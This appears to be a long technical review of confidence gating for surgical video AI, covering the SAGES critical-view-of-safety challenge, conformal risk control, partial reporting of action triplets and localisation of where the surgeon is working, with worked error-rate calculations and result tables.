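The program that gives every frame the same answer provides no basis for deciding which frames to defer to the surgeon. The fully certain program never makes a mistake, yet their Brier scores are almost equal. Disagreement among the annotators can even give the uninformative program the better score. If two annotators vote "met" and one votes "not met", the target is 0.60, and the fully certain program is penalized 0.16 for agreeing with the majority. The uninformative program benefits because disagreement moves the targets closer together.

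Farm's scores probably had this problem. They tended to fall below the target, as they would if the program gave scores near 0 to frames where the annotators were only moderately sure that the condition was not met. Recalibration could correct much of this error, but it could not fix Transformers' scores, which ranked the frames almost at random.

Some teams addressed confidence more directly in training. SDS-HD, from the German Cancer Research Center, used softened labels, with 0.15 for a frame where no annotator considered the condition met and 0.90 where all three did, which discouraged outputs near 0 or 1. CVS HUST trained its program to predict the annotators' confidence as well as their votes. The program estimated uncertainty well enough to come sixth, even though its recognition stayed at chance level.

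A very low Brier score is harder to get this way. Theator scored 0.022, less than half the uninformative program's score in the example, and it recognised the conditions about as well as Farm did, judging by average precision. Theator and SDS-HD would be sensible candidates for a gate, mainly because they did well in both contests.

### Expert doubt and model error

SAGES said the uncertainty contest aimed to represent the subjectivity of the assessment and the difficulty of annotation, and the contest did measure these. A gate instead needs an estimate of how likely a particular program is to be wrong about a particular frame.

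The program's uncertainty can differ from the annotators' in either direction. Suppose a program meets an unfamiliar camera and cannot make out the cystic duct, while three annotators see it clearly and set a target of 0.90. An output of 0.5 is right for a gate, because it hands the frame to the surgeon, but it brings a penalty of 0.16 in the contest. A program that had merely learned that such clips usually look fine could output 0.9 and receive no penalty. Annotators may also hesitate over a frame that the program labels correctly every time, and withholding that label would gain nothing if the surgeon hesitates too.

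There is still a good argument for deferring when experts would disagree, because a confidence score that reliably predicted disagreement could prompt the surgeon to keep dissecting until the view satisfied a stricter colleague. But the Brier score averages over all frames, so a good result does not show that a program can identify the ones experts would disagree on.

Nobody ran a deferral rule in the competition. The organisers set no threshold and measured neither coverage nor selective risk, although they could calculate both from the 13 programs' existing outputs. Xiang and colleagues point out that the challenge did not settle how to turn scores for single frames into a decision about an operation. They have since used the same recordings to test a rule for confirming the view.

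The uncertainty contest averaged the Brier scores for the three conditions and did not require a single confidence score for the complete view. A surgeon, however, may clip only when all three conditions are met. A program could be well calibrated on each condition and still be overconfident about the combination, for example if it multiplied three probabilities that tend to be wrong in the same frames.

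The organisers also chose the 90 seconds by finding when the surgeon applied the first clip and counting back. In a live operation, the system would have to detect that the surgeon was about to clip, or someone would have to switch it on.

### The operations that were left out

Every SAGES recording ends with the surgeon deciding to clip. The organisers excluded operations that the surgeon abandoned, converted to open surgery or did by another route, such as starting at the far end of the gallbladder. They rejected 387 of the 1,419 donated videos, some of them for other reasons, such as footage from outside the body. The exclusions made the videos comparable, but they also removed many of the operations in which the surgeon could not obtain the critical view and rightly did something else.

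Such operations are common when the gallbladder is acutely inflamed. Ceresoli, Graziano and colleagues (2026), in *Risk factors and outcomes of bailout procedures during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied 1,805 patients with acute inflammation at 22 hospitals in northern Italy. In 176 of them (9.8%), the surgeons converted to open surgery or removed only part of the gallbladder. The most common recorded reason, in just over half of the cases that had one, was that they could not achieve the critical view.

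This group also had more than half of the bile duct injuries, with six among its 176 patients (3.4%) compared with five among the other 1,629 (0.3%). The change of plan did not necessarily cause them, since the anatomy was already more dangerous, and in two cases an injury or bile leak was the reason for the change. Of the 176 operations, 108 were conversions, which the SAGES rules exclude outright. The other 68 were partial removals, and would qualify only if the recording showed the surgeon clipping the duct or artery in the usual way.

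The patients in the challenge differ from those whom such a system would eventually serve, although the 2024 design document describes the two groups as identical. Nobody knows at the first incision which operations will end in a change of plan, so a system in live use would be running during those too. A program most needs to lower its confidence when tissue is scarred and inflamed, and a test set with few patients with such tissue will tend to make both its accuracy and its confidence look better than they are.

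Organisers of a future challenge could include these operations by ending each clip when the surgeon decided to change course. In the operations where the surgeon changed course because they could not achieve the critical view, annotators would presumably judge most frames "not met". The organisers should then report how often each program confirmed the view anyway, and how high its scores were when it did.

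## Confirming the critical view of safety at a set error rate

Xiang and colleagues used the SAGES recordings to build a rule that either confirms the critical view before the surgeon applies clips or defers and prompts the surgeon to check again. They set its threshold to keep the rate of false confirmations at or below 10%, and the rate in the 300 test operations was well below that. But the system deferred in 95% of the operations, and about half of its few confirmations were wrong. The two error rates differ because they are shares of different totals.

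### Choosing a threshold from labelled operations

Conformal risk control sets a threshold so that errors stay below a chosen rate on average. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it from conformal prediction, which GUARDIAN uses to produce sets of possible labels.

Suppose a hospital has 100 labelled operations that played no part in training, called calibration operations. It wants the system to falsely confirm the critical view in at most 5% of operations. The system gives each operation one score and confirms the view if the score reaches the threshold. The developer starts with a very strict threshold, lowers it step by step and counts the false confirmations, k, among the n calibration operations. The threshold can keep falling as long as

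(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. With four false confirmations the left side is 5/101, or 4.95%, just under the target. A fifth would make it 6/101, or 5.9%, so the developer stops at four.

The extra 1 stands for the next operation. Nobody knows its label yet, so the developer counts it as a false confirmation. If someone did know the label, they could choose the loosest threshold that gives at most five false confirmations among all 101 operations. If the next operation is equally likely to be any of the 101, the chance that it is one of those false confirmations is at most 5/101. The real threshold is at least as strict, because the developer has already counted the next operation as an error, so the same limit applies.

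The argument holds for any model, though a poor one will have a high threshold and confirm the critical view in few operations. It also holds for small samples. If calibration produces no false confirmations, a 5% target needs only 19 operations and a 0.1% target needs 999, compared with about 3,000 for the 0.1% target under the rule of three.

Conformal risk control needs fewer operations because its guarantee is weaker. The rule of three gives 95% confidence about one particular system. Conformal risk control only limits the average error rate over all the calibration sets that a hospital might have collected, and a hospital usually collects one. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem on images of colon tissue, with prediction sets meant to contain the right label 90%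 of the time. When only 10 images were used for calibration, 19% of the calibrations produced sets that contained the right label less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, none did.

The threshold in the hospital example has the same weakness. If no two scores are equal, its true error rate will be above 5% in about 44% of calibrations and above 8% in about 9%. A stricter version of the method requires 90% confidence that the chosen threshold meets the limit. With 100 operations and a 5% limit, it would allow one false confirmation instead of four.

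### When the next operation is different

The step that treats the next operation as equally likely to be any of the 101 assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the operations carries no information and the next one does not differ systematically from the calibration operations. A new camera can violate this assumption, and so can a hospital that treats more inflamed gallbladders. If the new camera raises the scores of incomplete views, more of them will pass the threshold, and the calculation will not show this.

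The more the new operations differ from the calibration operations, the further the error rate can rise above its limit. When all the calibration operations come from one source, the rate can exceed the limit by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the old and new operations in the probability of any event. With a distance of 0.10, an error rate limited to 5% could reach 15%. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a looser bound that also covers calibration operations from several sources. But a hospital cannot calculate the distance for its own operations without labelling some of them.

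Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the assumption on microscope images of tumour tissue. They trained and calibrated models with images from three clinics. The prediction sets contained the right label at the guaranteed rate on new images from those clinics, but not on images from two other clinics. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from those two clinics restored the guaranteed rate. The guarantee also failed when the clinics stayed the same but the proportion of tumour images changed.

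*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes kidney disease models whose prediction sets should have contained the right answer for 90% of patients, but did so for only 22% to 25% of patients from a different database. Two of the models gave nearly all of these patients a single answer, which looked confident but was wrong for about three quarters of them. The paper recommends tracking how often the sets contain the right answer, as a warning that a model is outside its valid range. For surgical video, that would mean labelling a sample of operations from each new hospital, and the same labels could be used to recalibrate the threshold.

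### Four errors in 100 operations or in 20 confirmations

Even when exchangeability holds, limiting false confirmations to 5% of all operations does not limit the share of confirmations that are wrong. Suppose the system confirms the view in 20 of the 100 operations, and 4 of those confirmations are wrong. False confirmations make up 4% of all operations, which meets the target. But 20% of the confirmations that surgeons see are wrong. A system that confirmed the view in only four operations, and was wrong in all four, would also meet the target.

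*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) treats limiting risk over all cases and limiting selective risk, the error rate among passed outputs, as separate goals. The first suits someone who can tolerate a fixed amount of total harm, such as a company that can absorb a certain number of failed drug candidates. The second suits someone who wants to act only on low-risk outputs, which is the position of a surgeon deciding whether to clip.

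Selective risk is harder to control because a stricter threshold can increase it. If raising the threshold in the example removed ten correct confirmations and one wrong one, selective risk would rise from four in 20 to three in nine. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can fail badly when a stricter setting can increase the error. Bai and Jin offer a method that limits average selective risk, and *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) offers another, but both still rely on exchangeability.

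Xiang and colleagues calculate the error rate over a third group, the operations in which the critical view was incomplete. Under a 10% limit, the system may wrongly confirm the view in up to one in ten of these operations. This rate has the advantage of not depending on how often surgeons achieve the view. However, like the limit over all operations, it does not control the share of confirmations that are wrong.

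### What counts as a false confirmation

Each operation is one unit of analysis, represented by the 90 seconds before the first clip. Every second, a recognition model estimates the probability that each of the three conditions is met, and the system multiplies these probabilities. To ignore brief spikes, it uses the lowest product from the past three seconds. It confirms the view as soon as this value reaches the threshold. If the value never reaches it, the system defers to the surgeon.

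The system therefore has many chances to make a mistake in each operation. Xiang and colleagues allow for this by calibrating on the highest value in each recording. Their limit covers only a 90-second window, and a system that runs throughout the dissection would have more chances to cross the threshold by accident.

The labels come from the three SAGES annotators' judgments of each clip as a whole. The view counts as complete if at least two of them considered each condition met, as happened in 205 of the 700 training recordings. A false confirmation occurs when the system confirms the view in an operation that does not meet this standard. It means that the panel disagreed with the system, and does not indicate whether the patient was injured.

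Xiang and colleagues call an incomplete view disputed if one annotator considered all three conditions met, and clear if none did. They also count a confirmation as premature if the view was eventually complete but the system confirmed it before the first labelled frame in which a majority of annotators considered each condition met.

### Why the errors collect in disputed operations

Xiang and colleagues first tried an ordinary conformal threshold with a 10% limit on false confirmations. With 495 incomplete views, the formula allows 48 false confirmations, since 49/496 is just under 10%. They trained and tested on different parts of the 700 recordings in turn. The system falsely confirmed 9.9% of incomplete views overall, but 20.7% of the disputed ones and 5.8% of the clear ones.

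A single threshold passes the incomplete views with the highest scores. If the model's scores match surgeons' judgments, these will be the views that nearly satisfied the panel. If the model improves at rejecting the clear cases, the threshold can fall until the total error rate is back at 10%, and the added errors will be disputed cases. With 27% of incomplete views disputed and the total held at 10%, reducing the error rate among clear cases from 6% to 3% raises the rate among disputed cases from 21% to 29%.

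Xiang and colleagues prove that a more accurate model confirms more disputed cases under an ordinary threshold if the annotators are drawn at random from a larger pool and the less accurate model is a noisier version of the better one. The experimental evidence is weaker. Across 11 models, accuracy correlated with the disputed error rate at 0.89, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. In the final test, the less accurate of two models falsely confirmed more disputed operations (12 compared with 8).

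An average error rate can hide similar failures in other tasks. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) applied ordinary conformal risk control to outlining polyps in images of the gut. The overall error stayed below its 10% limit, but the error exceeded 10% for the two groups with the largest polyps.

It is debatable whether confirming a disputed operation is a mistake, since one trained annotator out of three would have done the same. Xiang and colleagues estimate that a new panel would reject 57% of the disputed operations that a model like theirs confirms. For an ideal model, one that predicts exactly how the whole pool of annotators would vote, the figure falls to 39%, so a much better model might be marked wrong for agreeing with most experts. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how opinions vary in the pool, and three votes per recording are too few to verify those assumptions.

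### A separate limit for each group

To protect the disputed cases, Xiang and colleagues developed a stricter rule, certified confirmation. It applies a 10% limit to nine error rates at once:

- false confirmations among all incomplete views;
- false confirmations among disputed views;
- premature confirmations among complete views;
- false confirmations in each of six groups defined by equipment maker or country.

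For each of the nine error rates, the rule calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were 10%. The threshold can fall only while all nine probabilities are at most 10%. Among the 135 disputed recordings, eight errors pass the test because a system with a true error rate of 10% would make eight or fewer only 7% of the time. Nine errors fail because the probability of nine or fewer is 12%. The ordinary formula, applied to the disputed recordings alone, would have allowed 12 errors.

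The system applies the same threshold to every operation, so it does not require information about whether a panel would dispute the view, which would be unavailable during surgery. The rule uses the panel's individual votes only for calibration, but a hospital that keeps only the majority label cannot calibrate it and so cannot use it.

The rule also requires enough examples in every group. Even with no errors, a group needs at least 22 recordings to support a 10% limit, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. The 135 disputed recordings therefore cannot support a 1% limit. A 0.1% limit would require 2,302 disputed recordings, or roughly 12,000 operations if disputes were as common as in the training set.

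### Results in 300 operations

Xiang and colleagues fixed the model and both thresholds before they downloaded the test labels, and ran the test once. The view was complete in 62 of the 300 operations and incomplete in the other 238, 39 of which were disputed.

| | Ordinary conformal threshold | Certified confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Operations confirmed | 54 of 300 (18%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Operations deferred | 246 of 300 (82%) | 285 of 300 (95%) |
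| False confirmations, as a share of all operations | 25 of 300 (8.3%) | 7 of 300 (2.3%) |
| As a share of incomplete views | 25 of 238 (10.5%) | 7 of 238 (2.9%) |
| As a share of disputed views | 8 of 39 (20.5%) | 2 of 39 (5.1%) |
| As a share of confirmations (selective risk) | 25 of 54 (46%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Complete views confirmed, and not too early | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |

The ordinary threshold came close to its 10% target for incomplete views as a whole but missed it for the disputed ones. All eight disputed views it confirmed lacked either the two structures or the cleared triangle.

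Certified confirmation did better on both counts, but the test was too small to prove that it meets its error limits. It made two errors in 39 disputed operations, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 15%. With one maker's equipment, the system falsely confirmed 5 of 36 incomplete views (14%).

The stricter threshold removed 18 of the 25 false confirmations, but it also removed 21 of the 29 correct ones, so selective risk stayed about the same. Among the highest-scoring test operations, a higher score did little to distinguish complete views from incomplete ones. The 15 remaining confirmations are too few to be sure of this, and in the 700 training recordings the stricter threshold did reduce selective risk, from 32% to 21%. But when Xiang and colleagues tried to certify a limit on selective risk directly, they could not certify even a 30% limit at any threshold.

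A better model could confirm more complete views, but the limit would still allow many wrong confirmations. If a system confirmed all 62 complete views and wrongly confirmed 10% of the 238 incomplete ones, about 28% of its confirmations would be wrong.

The result also depends heavily on how often surgeons achieve the view. If they achieved it in 90% of operations, as in some of the studies that Alapatt and colleagues cite, and the system kept the same error rates for complete and incomplete views, fewer than 3% of its confirmations would be wrong. A hospital would have to know its own proportion of complete views before it could tell surgeons how likely a confirmation is to be wrong.

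In the test, a confirmation raised the chance that the view was complete from 21% to 53%, which is still far too low for clipping. A surgeon would learn very little from a deferral, which is a request to check again, because the system deferred in 19 out of 20 operations and the view was incomplete in 81% of those, compared with 79% of all operations.

The system can also name the conditions it considers unmet, which would make a deferral more useful. However, it caught only 43% to 57% of missing conditions, depending on the condition, and identified every missing condition in just 15% of disputed operations. Xiang and colleagues describe the rule, which no surgeon has used, as a conservative second check that does not authorise clipping.

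### New equipment and other countries

The test recordings were not fully exchangeable with the calibration recordings. The view was complete in 29% of the training set and 21% of the test set, and disputed cases made up 27% of the incomplete views in the training set and 16% in the test set. The limits for disputed and premature confirmations would still hold if only these proportions changed, because each limit applies within a single category. But recordings from the same hospital also resemble one another, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee covers the system exactly as they tested it.

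They therefore tested the rule on unfamiliar sources. They calibrated the threshold without any recordings from one country or equipment maker, then applied it to those recordings, and repeated this for 21 such groups. Certified confirmation falsely confirmed 5% of the disputed views in the excluded groups, compared with 21% for the ordinary threshold. This is good evidence that the protection does not depend on calibrating with a particular camera brand. However, the recognition model had trained on recordings from those sources, so a camera new to the model could be harder.

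### Intervals for the movement of an instrument

Conformal methods can also give a range for a predicted number. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (Sangalli, Sarwin et al., 2025) applies them to video of pituitary surgery, in which the surgeon goes through the nose to reach a gland at the base of the brain. The model uses 64 frames to predict the direction and length of the instrument's movement over the next eight. Its average error is large, at 47° for direction and 0.2 for length, relative to image size.

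In the simplest version, the developer collects the model's errors on calibration footage and finds the size that, say, 60% of them do not exceed. The interval for a new prediction extends that far on either side of it. Sangalli and colleagues calibrated on six patients and tested on four others, and repeated this 20 times with the patients shuffled. The table gives the averages for this version.

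| Interval for | Contained the truth (60% target) | Width | Contained the truth (70% target) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 59.7% | 78.5° | 69.8% | 111.9° |
| Length | 59.5% | 0.25 | 67.9% | 0.31 |
| Both, uncorrected | 31.0% | as above | 43.8% | as above |
| Both, corrected | 59.3% | 169.8° and 0.41 | 67.8% | 211.6° and 0.50 |

Each interval contained the truth nearly as often as its target required, but both did so together much less often, because either one can fail. The correction in the table splits the permitted error between them. For a 60% joint target, each interval must contain the truth 80% of the time, which makes both much wider. At the 70% target, the corrected interval for direction excludes only about 40% of the circle.

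The critical view raises the same problem, since the system must be right about all three conditions. If it falsely confirmed each condition in at most 5% of operations, it could still falsely confirm at least one in up to 15%. Xiang and colleagues avoid this by combining the three probabilities into one score and calibrating that score.

The results also varied widely around these averages. For length, the share of intervals that contained the true value had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across the 20 shuffles. Sangalli and colleagues attribute this to instruments leaving the picture, but calibrating on only six patients probably contributed. A hospital that calibrated once could easily find that 48% or 72% of intervals contained the true value, instead of 60%.

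The simple version cannot serve as a gate because every prediction gets an interval of the same width. Sangalli and colleagues also tested a version that uses a second network to adjust the width for each video sequence. It narrowed the average interval for direction from 78.5° to 69.3° at the 60% target. A gate could defer to the surgeon when this interval is wide, but they did not test whether wide intervals coincide with large errors. They conceded in their reply to the conference's reviewers that the intervals were "not especially tight" and that nobody has yet defined how tight they must be for surgical use.

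## Reporting only the part that is likely correct: action reports and camera points

When a model correctly recognises a hook and its dissecting motion but names the wrong tissue, an ordinary gate must either show the mistake or discard the two correct labels too. Xue and colleagues add a third choice for action triplets, showing only the part that is probably right. A small scorer network estimates whether another model's output is correct, and this estimate determines how much to show. The same group's *Selective Surgical Action-Center Localization* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained scorer for a different output, the point in the picture where the surgeon is working.

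### Shortening a triplet

The idea of a partial answer comes from image classification. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads a brain scan and assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumour types. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold all three, although together they give a 0.99 probability that the tumour is malignant. The paper's climbing rule starts with the most likely specific answer and moves to broader ones until the confidence reaches the threshold.

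For a triplet, the broader answers are shorter. The system can show the instrument, verb and target, the instrument and verb, or the instrument alone. It drops the target first because models recognise targets least well. *Grounding Surgical Action Triplets with Instrument Instance Segmentation* (Alabi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset that Xue and colleagues used, which links each triplet to an outline of its instrument. Alabi, Wei and colleagues note that tissues often lack clear boundaries and that even expert surgeons define them inconsistently.

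Shortening a triplet does not correct it. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.35 to "hook, dissect, gallbladder", 0.30 to "hook, coagulate, gallbladder" and 0.30 to "hook, coagulate, liver". The most likely triplet contains "dissect", although "coagulate" is the more likely verb, with a total probability of 0.60. The system only shortens the most likely triplet, so it cannot replace "dissect" with "coagulate". At best, it drops "dissect" as doubtful and shows only the hook.

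### The scorer and the DELTA rule

The recognition model outlines each instance (one instrument in one frame) and assigns it a triplet. If the model's confidence in the instrument is high enough, the system admits the instance and includes at least the instrument's name in the output.

For each instance, the scorer estimates the probability that the instrument is right, that the instrument and verb are both right, and that the whole triplet is right. In each case, the predicted outline must also overlap sufficiently with the true one. Xue and colleagues collected realistic mistakes for training by dividing 29 videos into three groups and running a model on each group that had been trained on the other two. They also capped the scores so that a whole triplet never scores higher than the instrument and verb within it.

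A rule called DELTA then chooses the level of detail. Each level has a weight w equal to the share of the triplet that it shows, which is 1/3 for the instrument, 2/3 for the instrument and verb, and 1 for the full triplet. If p is the scorer's probability that everything shown is correct, the value of a level is

v = w · p − λ · w · (1 − p)

The first term is the expected credit for a correct report, and the second is the expected penalty for a wrong one. λ sets how heavily errors count. DELTA shows the level with the highest value.

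With λ = 1, which Xue and colleagues used for their 10% error target, suppose the scorer gives an instance of "hook, dissect, gallbladder" the following scores:

| Shown | Weight | Score | Expected credit | Expected penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | 1/3 | 0.98 | 0.327 | 0.007 | 0.320 |
| Hook, dissect | 2/3 | 0.93 | 0.620 | 0.047 | 0.573 |
| Hook, dissect, gallbladder | 1 | 0.76 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0.520 |

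The system shows "hook, dissect" and leaves the target blank, even though the full triplet has a 76% chance of being right. It does this because the gain over showing the hook alone is larger for the pair (0.253) than for the triplet (0.200). It would have shown the target if the last score had been at least 0.79. A very similar example in the paper has gains of 0.251 and 0.207.

A smaller λ makes the system show more. For a 20% error target, Xue and colleagues used a λ of 0.15. With that λ, the full triplet described above would have a value of 0.72 and the pair 0.61, so the system would show the triplet's target. For a 5% error target, they used a λ of 3.35, which would make the full triplet's value negative.

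The weights measure only how much of the triplet is displayed. A wrong label on the cystic duct counts as much as a wrong label on the liver, although the first could matter far more to the patient. Xue and colleagues suggest that a later study could derive the weights from a particular task, including how much it matters when a correct label is left out.

### Results in eight operations

Xue and colleagues chose the thresholds and λ on five videos and tested the system on eight others, which contained 5,641 frames. At the 10% target, the system admitted 8,010 instances and named the instrument correctly in 7,376 of them. The frames contained 8,934 labelled instruments, so about 17% of these instruments had no correct report at any level of detail.

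The main error measure is weighted risk, which is the share of the displayed weight that belongs to wrong reports. A report counts as wrong if any label in it is wrong. Suppose a system shows four full triplets, each with a weight of 1, and six pairs, each with a weight of 2/3, for a total weight of 8. One triplet with a wrong target gives a weighted risk of 1/8, or 12.5%, while one wrong pair gives 8.3%. Every video counts equally, regardless of length.

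The table compares DELTA with four alternatives. The all-or-nothing gate shows a full triplet if its score is high enough and nothing otherwise. The simple threshold shows the longest version whose score passes a fixed value, as in the climbing rule. The last column gives the total weight of the correct reports per 100 frames.

| Rule | Reports shown | Correct full triplets | Weighted risk | Correct weight per 100 frames |
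|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument only | 8,010 | 0 | 4.78% | 45.63 |
| Every full triplet | 8,010 | 5,015 | 33.24% | 95.97 |
| All-or-nothing gate | 1,348 | 1,201 | 11.30% | 26.80 |
| Simple threshold | 8,010 | 1,550 | 9.19% | 85.51 |
| DELTA | 8,010 | 1,455 | 9.66% | 88.93 |

The all-or-nothing gate withheld 83% of the instances and still missed its 10% target. At a 5% target, every threshold that Xue and colleagues tried either allowed too much error in the five calibration videos or withheld everything, so the gate showed nothing. DELTA met both targets in the eight test videos, with weighted risks of 9.66% and 3.92%. Of the 6,662 instances that the all-or-nothing gate withheld at the 10% target, DELTA gave a correct partial report for 5,329 (80%). Most of these reports showed an instrument and verb, and 1,601 showed only an instrument.

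DELTA achieves this by leaving 6,353 of the 8,010 targets blank. Of these, 3,668 were correct, 2,203 were wrong, and 482 belonged to instances that matched no labelled instrument. The system showed the other 1,657 as full triplets, of which 1,455 were correct and 202, or 12%, were wrong.

The scorer separates correct triplets from incorrect ones. DELTA showed the full triplet for 29% of the instances where the triplet was correct and only 7% of those where it was wrong. However, someone who needs complete triplets gains little from partial reports. At the 20% target, the all-or-nothing gate showed 3,917 correct full triplets, while DELTA showed 3,802.

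Having a middle level, which shows only the instrument and verb, matters more than the exact rule. Without that level, DELTA's correct weight per 100 frames fell from 88.93 to 65.80, even after Xue and colleagues recalibrated it. The middle level helped in all eight videos and under all three rules they tried. But the measure gives equal weight to a correct verb and a correct instrument, so the gain disappears if the verb is worth nothing to the reader.

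### Counting the wrong reports one by one

A reader who sees the reports one at a time would find a higher error rate than the weighted risk. When the system shows only instruments, every report has the same weight, so weighting by detail makes no difference. The published risk is 4.78%, but 634 of the 8,010 reports, or 7.9%, are wrong. The published figure is lower because it counts each video equally, and a larger share of the reports in longer videos are wrong.

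Counted in the same way, 147 of the all-or-nothing gate's 1,348 reports were wrong, or 11%. Based on the published counts, between 928 and 1,226 of DELTA's reports were wrong, or 12% to 15%. DELTA therefore gives correct information about many more instances, but its reports are no more reliable than the all-or-nothing gate's.

More than half of DELTA's wrong reports, 634 in all, have a wrong instrument or no matching instrument. Hiding the verb and target cannot fix these reports, because the system always shows the instrument. The system would have to admit fewer instances or be able to withhold an entire report after scoring it.

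### The same settings on three more operations

Xue and colleagues also ran the system, with its settings unchanged, on three more videos from the same collection. At the 10% target, DELTA's weighted risk was 17.8%, compared with 9.7% on the eight test videos. The simple threshold's risk was 16.4% on the new videos. All three rules exceeded all three targets, with risks of 9% to 10% at the 5% target and 26% to 27% at the 20% target.

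Three videos are too few to show the usual risk, and five calibration videos are too few to set it reliably. Xue and colleagues chose settings that met the target in those five, with no allowance for the next operation being worse. Conformal risk control, the method behind the thresholds in the previous section, includes such an allowance. If each operation counts as one unit, this allowance means that five operations cannot support a target below 1/6, or 17%, even if they contain no errors.

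Footage from another hospital would probably be an even harder test, and staff there would have to check both which instruments the system accepts and how much detail it reports.

### Finding where the surgeon is working

In keyhole surgery, an assistant usually holds the camera and must keep the surgeon's work in view. Ebrahimzadeh, Esmaeili and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Consensus on Criteria for the Automated Assessment of Laparoscopic Camera Navigation*, asked 23 surgeons to choose the five most important of 14 camera skills. The most common choice, made by 19 surgeons, was keeping the action in the centre. A system that locates the action could guide a robotic camera holder or measure how well an assistant handled the camera.

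Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues rated the technology for measuring this skill as ready, largely because programs can find instrument tips very accurately. The camera-point study by Xue and colleagues suggests that finding the action itself is much harder. It used 5,000 frames, 100 from each of 50 operations. In 1,453 of these frames, the action had no centre or only an ambiguous one, so the correct output was no point.

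In the other 3,547 frames, a point counted as correct if it lay within a tenth of the image diagonal from the labelled centre. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, this is about 220 pixels, so the circle of acceptable points is almost a quarter as wide as the image. A gate should catch two kinds of mistake: points too far from the labelled centre and points in frames that have no labelled centre.

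Both models in the comparison produce a heatmap, which assigns each pixel a number that is higher where the action is more likely to be. The baseline model learns to reproduce a spot of heat around the labelled centre and outputs the hottest pixel. The improved model also learns to reduce the distance between its output and the labelled centre, and it outputs the average position of all the heat. Before any gating, the baseline produced 46.58 correct points per 100 frames and the improved model produced 49.07, a gain of 2.49.

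### How a gate can cancel a better model

Xue and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which points to show. One uses the entropy of the heatmap, which increases as the heat spreads out. The other uses a trained scorer to predict whether a frame has a centre and the point is close enough to it.

This scorer is a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. It has 523 inputs: 512 summarise the image, eight describe the heatmap, two are the coordinates of the point, and one is a separate estimate of whether the frame has a centre. Xue and colleagues trained it on ten operations that the point-finding model had not learned from, and tested it on ten others. They repeated this five times so that every operation was used for testing once.

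The gate showed the 80 highest-scoring points from the 100 frames of each operation. All figures except the selective risk are per 100 frames:

| Model and gate | Correct points before gating | Correct points withheld | Correct points shown | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, entropy | 46.58 | 3.08 | 43.50 | 45.63% |
| Baseline, trained scorer | 46.58 | 2.38 | 44.20 | 44.75% |
| Improved, entropy | 49.07 | 6.15 | 42.92 | 46.35% |
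| Improved, trained scorer | 49.07 | 2.99 | 46.08 | 42.40% |

The improved model produced 2.49 more correct points, but the entropy gate withheld 3.07 more correct points, so the person watching would see 0.58 fewer. The 95% interval for this change runs from a loss of 1.65 to a gain of 0.51, so entropy may have cancelled the improvement without reversing it. The trained scorer withheld only 0.61 more correct points, leaving a gain of 1.88 (interval 0.94 to 2.79). The number of correct points rose in 33 operations and fell in 13.

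Entropy probably suits the improved model less well because that model places its point at the average position of the heat. A broad patch of heat around the right place has high entropy, but its average position can be very accurate. Entropy measures how concentrated the heat is, while the scorer learned from examples which heatmaps lead to correct points. Anyone who replaces a recognition model should therefore test the gate again, even if the new model is more accurate.

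Exactly what the scorer learned to predict mattered less. A version that learned only whether a frame has a centre, not whether the point is accurate, left 46.05 correct points on display, compared with 46.08. It showed fewer points in frames without a centre but more points in the wrong place. Frames where the action has no clear centre may look much like frames where the centre is hard to find.

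A selective risk of 42.4% is still very high, but most of it comes from the model and the choice of coverage. The gate must show 80 of every 100 points, and only 49.07 of the 100 are correct, so even a perfect ranking would give a selective risk of 38.7%. Choosing at random would give 50.9%. The trained scorer achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over chance, and entropy achieved about 37%.

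At 80% coverage, the gate withheld 20 points per 100 frames. Of these, 17 were wrong, but another 34 wrong points passed. Even a perfect scorer would have to reduce coverage to about 55% to bring selective risk down to 10%, and a real scorer would have to withhold more.

### Why a live gate cannot take the top 80%

The gate in these comparisons ranks all 100 frames of an operation by score and shows the points for the top 80. During surgery, the system has to decide at once whether to show a point, but the point's rank depends on frames that have not been recorded yet. A point with a score of 0.45 in the tenth minute might rank 60th if the rest of the operation is difficult to follow, or 95th if it is easy.

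A fixed share also does not adjust for how difficult the operation is. If a model placed 95 of 100 points correctly, the gate would still withhold 20, and at least 15 of those would be correct. If the model placed only 20 correctly, the gate would show at least 60 wrong ones. A version that compared each score with those from the past few minutes could work live but would have the same weakness.

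Ranking is reasonable for use after the operation. A department assessing a trainee's camera work could rank the frames in the finished recording and use only the highest-ranked 80%. Even then, more than 40% of the points would be wrong, which would make the assessment unreliable unless many of the errors averaged out.

For live use, Xue and colleagues also tested a fixed threshold. They chose the score that 80% of the points in the ten scorer-training operations met or exceeded, then applied it unchanged to the test operations. Each decision needs only the current frame. Processing took about 23 milliseconds per frame on a consumer graphics card, fast enough for live video.

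On average the threshold worked as intended, with 79% coverage and 46.85 correct points per 100 frames. Of all the displayed points, 40.7% were wrong, slightly fewer than with the fixed share. But coverage in individual operations ranged from 25.5% to 100%, with a median of 84.5%.

Some variation in coverage across operations is desirable, because a gate should withhold more when the model makes more errors. But operations with similar coverage had quite different selective risks, whereas risk would be fairly even if errors alone explained the variation. Part of the variation must therefore come from confidence scores that run higher or lower in some operations without a matching change in accuracy.

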